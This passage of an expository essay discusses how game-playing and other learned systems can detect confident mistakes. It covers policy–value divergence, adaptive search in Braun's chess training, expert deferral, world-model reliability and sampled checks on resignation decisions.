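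Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested when an agent facing unfamiliar tasks should hand control to an expert, with a penalty for each step of help. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Simple measures of the agent's confidence beat a novelty detector in ten of the 19. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in advance, was often competitive with more complex methods. Because random checks don't depend on confidence, checking a tenth of all decisions will cover about a tenth of the confident mistakes, whereas a confidence threshold may miss them all.

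### When the policy and the value function disagree

A game-playing network gives two opinions that a program can compare. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) measures the difference as

D = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is the policy's probability for move a, and q(a) is the probability it would have if the program chose moves by the value function. If the policy splits two moves 90% to 10% and the value function implies the reverse, D is about 1.76. If both imply the same split, D is 0.

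This comparison could have caught most of Leela's forgotten solutions, but it already requires a search one move deep. A practical check would also have to avoid flagging positions where the policy is right.

The value function isn't always more reliable either. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a longer account of the same research, found that AlphaZero's value estimates were poor in positions it had rarely or never visited. D is also 0 when both opinions favour the same blunder, as can happen when KataGo misjudges a ring of stones.

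### Search that adapts to the position

Some programs look for signs of trouble during the search and search longer where it seems useful. Braun tried three ways to do this to save computation while training a chess network. In more than a quarter of positions, a search with 600 visits chose a different move from one with 10,000 visits, so searching longer in some positions could help.

The first idea was to stop searching once most visits had gone to one move, but simple thresholds tended to stop too soon because positions with moderately concentrated visits often gained the most from further search. Positions with widely spread visits gained little, perhaps because several moves were about equally good, as in the near-tie above.

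Next, Braun trained the network to predict how far the result of a short search would differ from that of a long one. This directed more of the search towards contested positions and brought the results closer to those of deep searches. Yet the networks trained on these results were about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun suggests that the network learned little from the short searches because they mostly repeated its existing judgments. A third version decided when to stop during the search. It skipped about 14% of the search but made training only about 3% faster, with no clear effect on playing strength.

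These experiments examined training efficiency, not safety in unfamiliar positions. Still, a confident mistake would be hard for any such method to detect. A policy that strongly favours the wrong move directs most of the early visits there, and if the value function also rates that move highly, the search appears finished.

### When is it reasonable to act without planning?

Since every warning signal can miss confident errors, the decision to rely on a policy should also depend on facts about the task.

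The training data should cover the situations the system will face, including those where the usual answer is wrong. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's requirement that an expert have practised in a regular environment. Engineers can test coverage before deployment by deliberately changing conditions, as the robot benchmarks do.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, ten seconds of calculation took time worth 1 point, which was too much for a 2% chance of gaining 10 points. The same calculation would be worthwhile for a 2% chance of saving a won game from certain defeat, because that chance is worth 2 points. Designers often know in advance which actions can't be undone, such as certain pushes in Sokoban, and can require a check before them however confident the policy is.

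The time available also limits how much a system can check. A car about to hit something has no time for a long search, so it needs a quick default such as braking. When there is more time, slowing down can also give the system a chance to check its judgment.

Finally, planning needs a model that reliably predicts the effects of actions, and a model can do well on other measures without doing this. Vakalis tested three learned models of a simulated running robot. A simple readout could recover the robot's current speed from each model's internal state, but the models' predictions of the effects of actions five steps later were less accurate than assuming the actions had no effect. In a comparison of five versions of a different model, errors in predicting reward stayed low even where errors about the effects of actions were large and the robot performed badly. Where no reliable model exists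 and mistakes are serious, gathering more information or asking a person is safer than trusting the policy or the plan.

Regular checks on a sample of decisions can reveal whether a system's learned judgment is still reliable. Braun's program resigns games it evaluates as lost, which saves computation but could teach it false results. It therefore plays a fifth of its games to the end without resigning and counts how often it would have resigned too early. It may resign at a given threshold only after at least 100 such cases and if the error rate is very likely to be below 2.5%. This tests confident judgments against real outcomes, though only in the kinds of position that the program reaches.

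### Turning search results into better judgment

When a check finds a mistake, training can correct the policy. If the policy trains on the search's visit counts, as AlphaZero's does, the program may find the right move next time with little or no search.

Braun's program draws 70% of its training examples with a preference for positions where search changed the move probabilities most. It draws the rest evenly from all stored positions so that ordinary play doesn't suffer. It also starts about half its games from earlier positions that still have a promising move to try, so it experiences lines it would otherwise have missed.

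But the program has to meet a situation, or something close to it, before it can learn from searching there. The search must also find the right answer, or training will reinforce the mistake. Even then, what the program learns may not generalize far, as when KataGo learned to stop one attack and lost to the next. The rat in Daw and colleagues' model also needs direct experience to learn. The stored value of pressing the lever begins to fall only once the rat has experienced the spoiled food as the result of its own actions.
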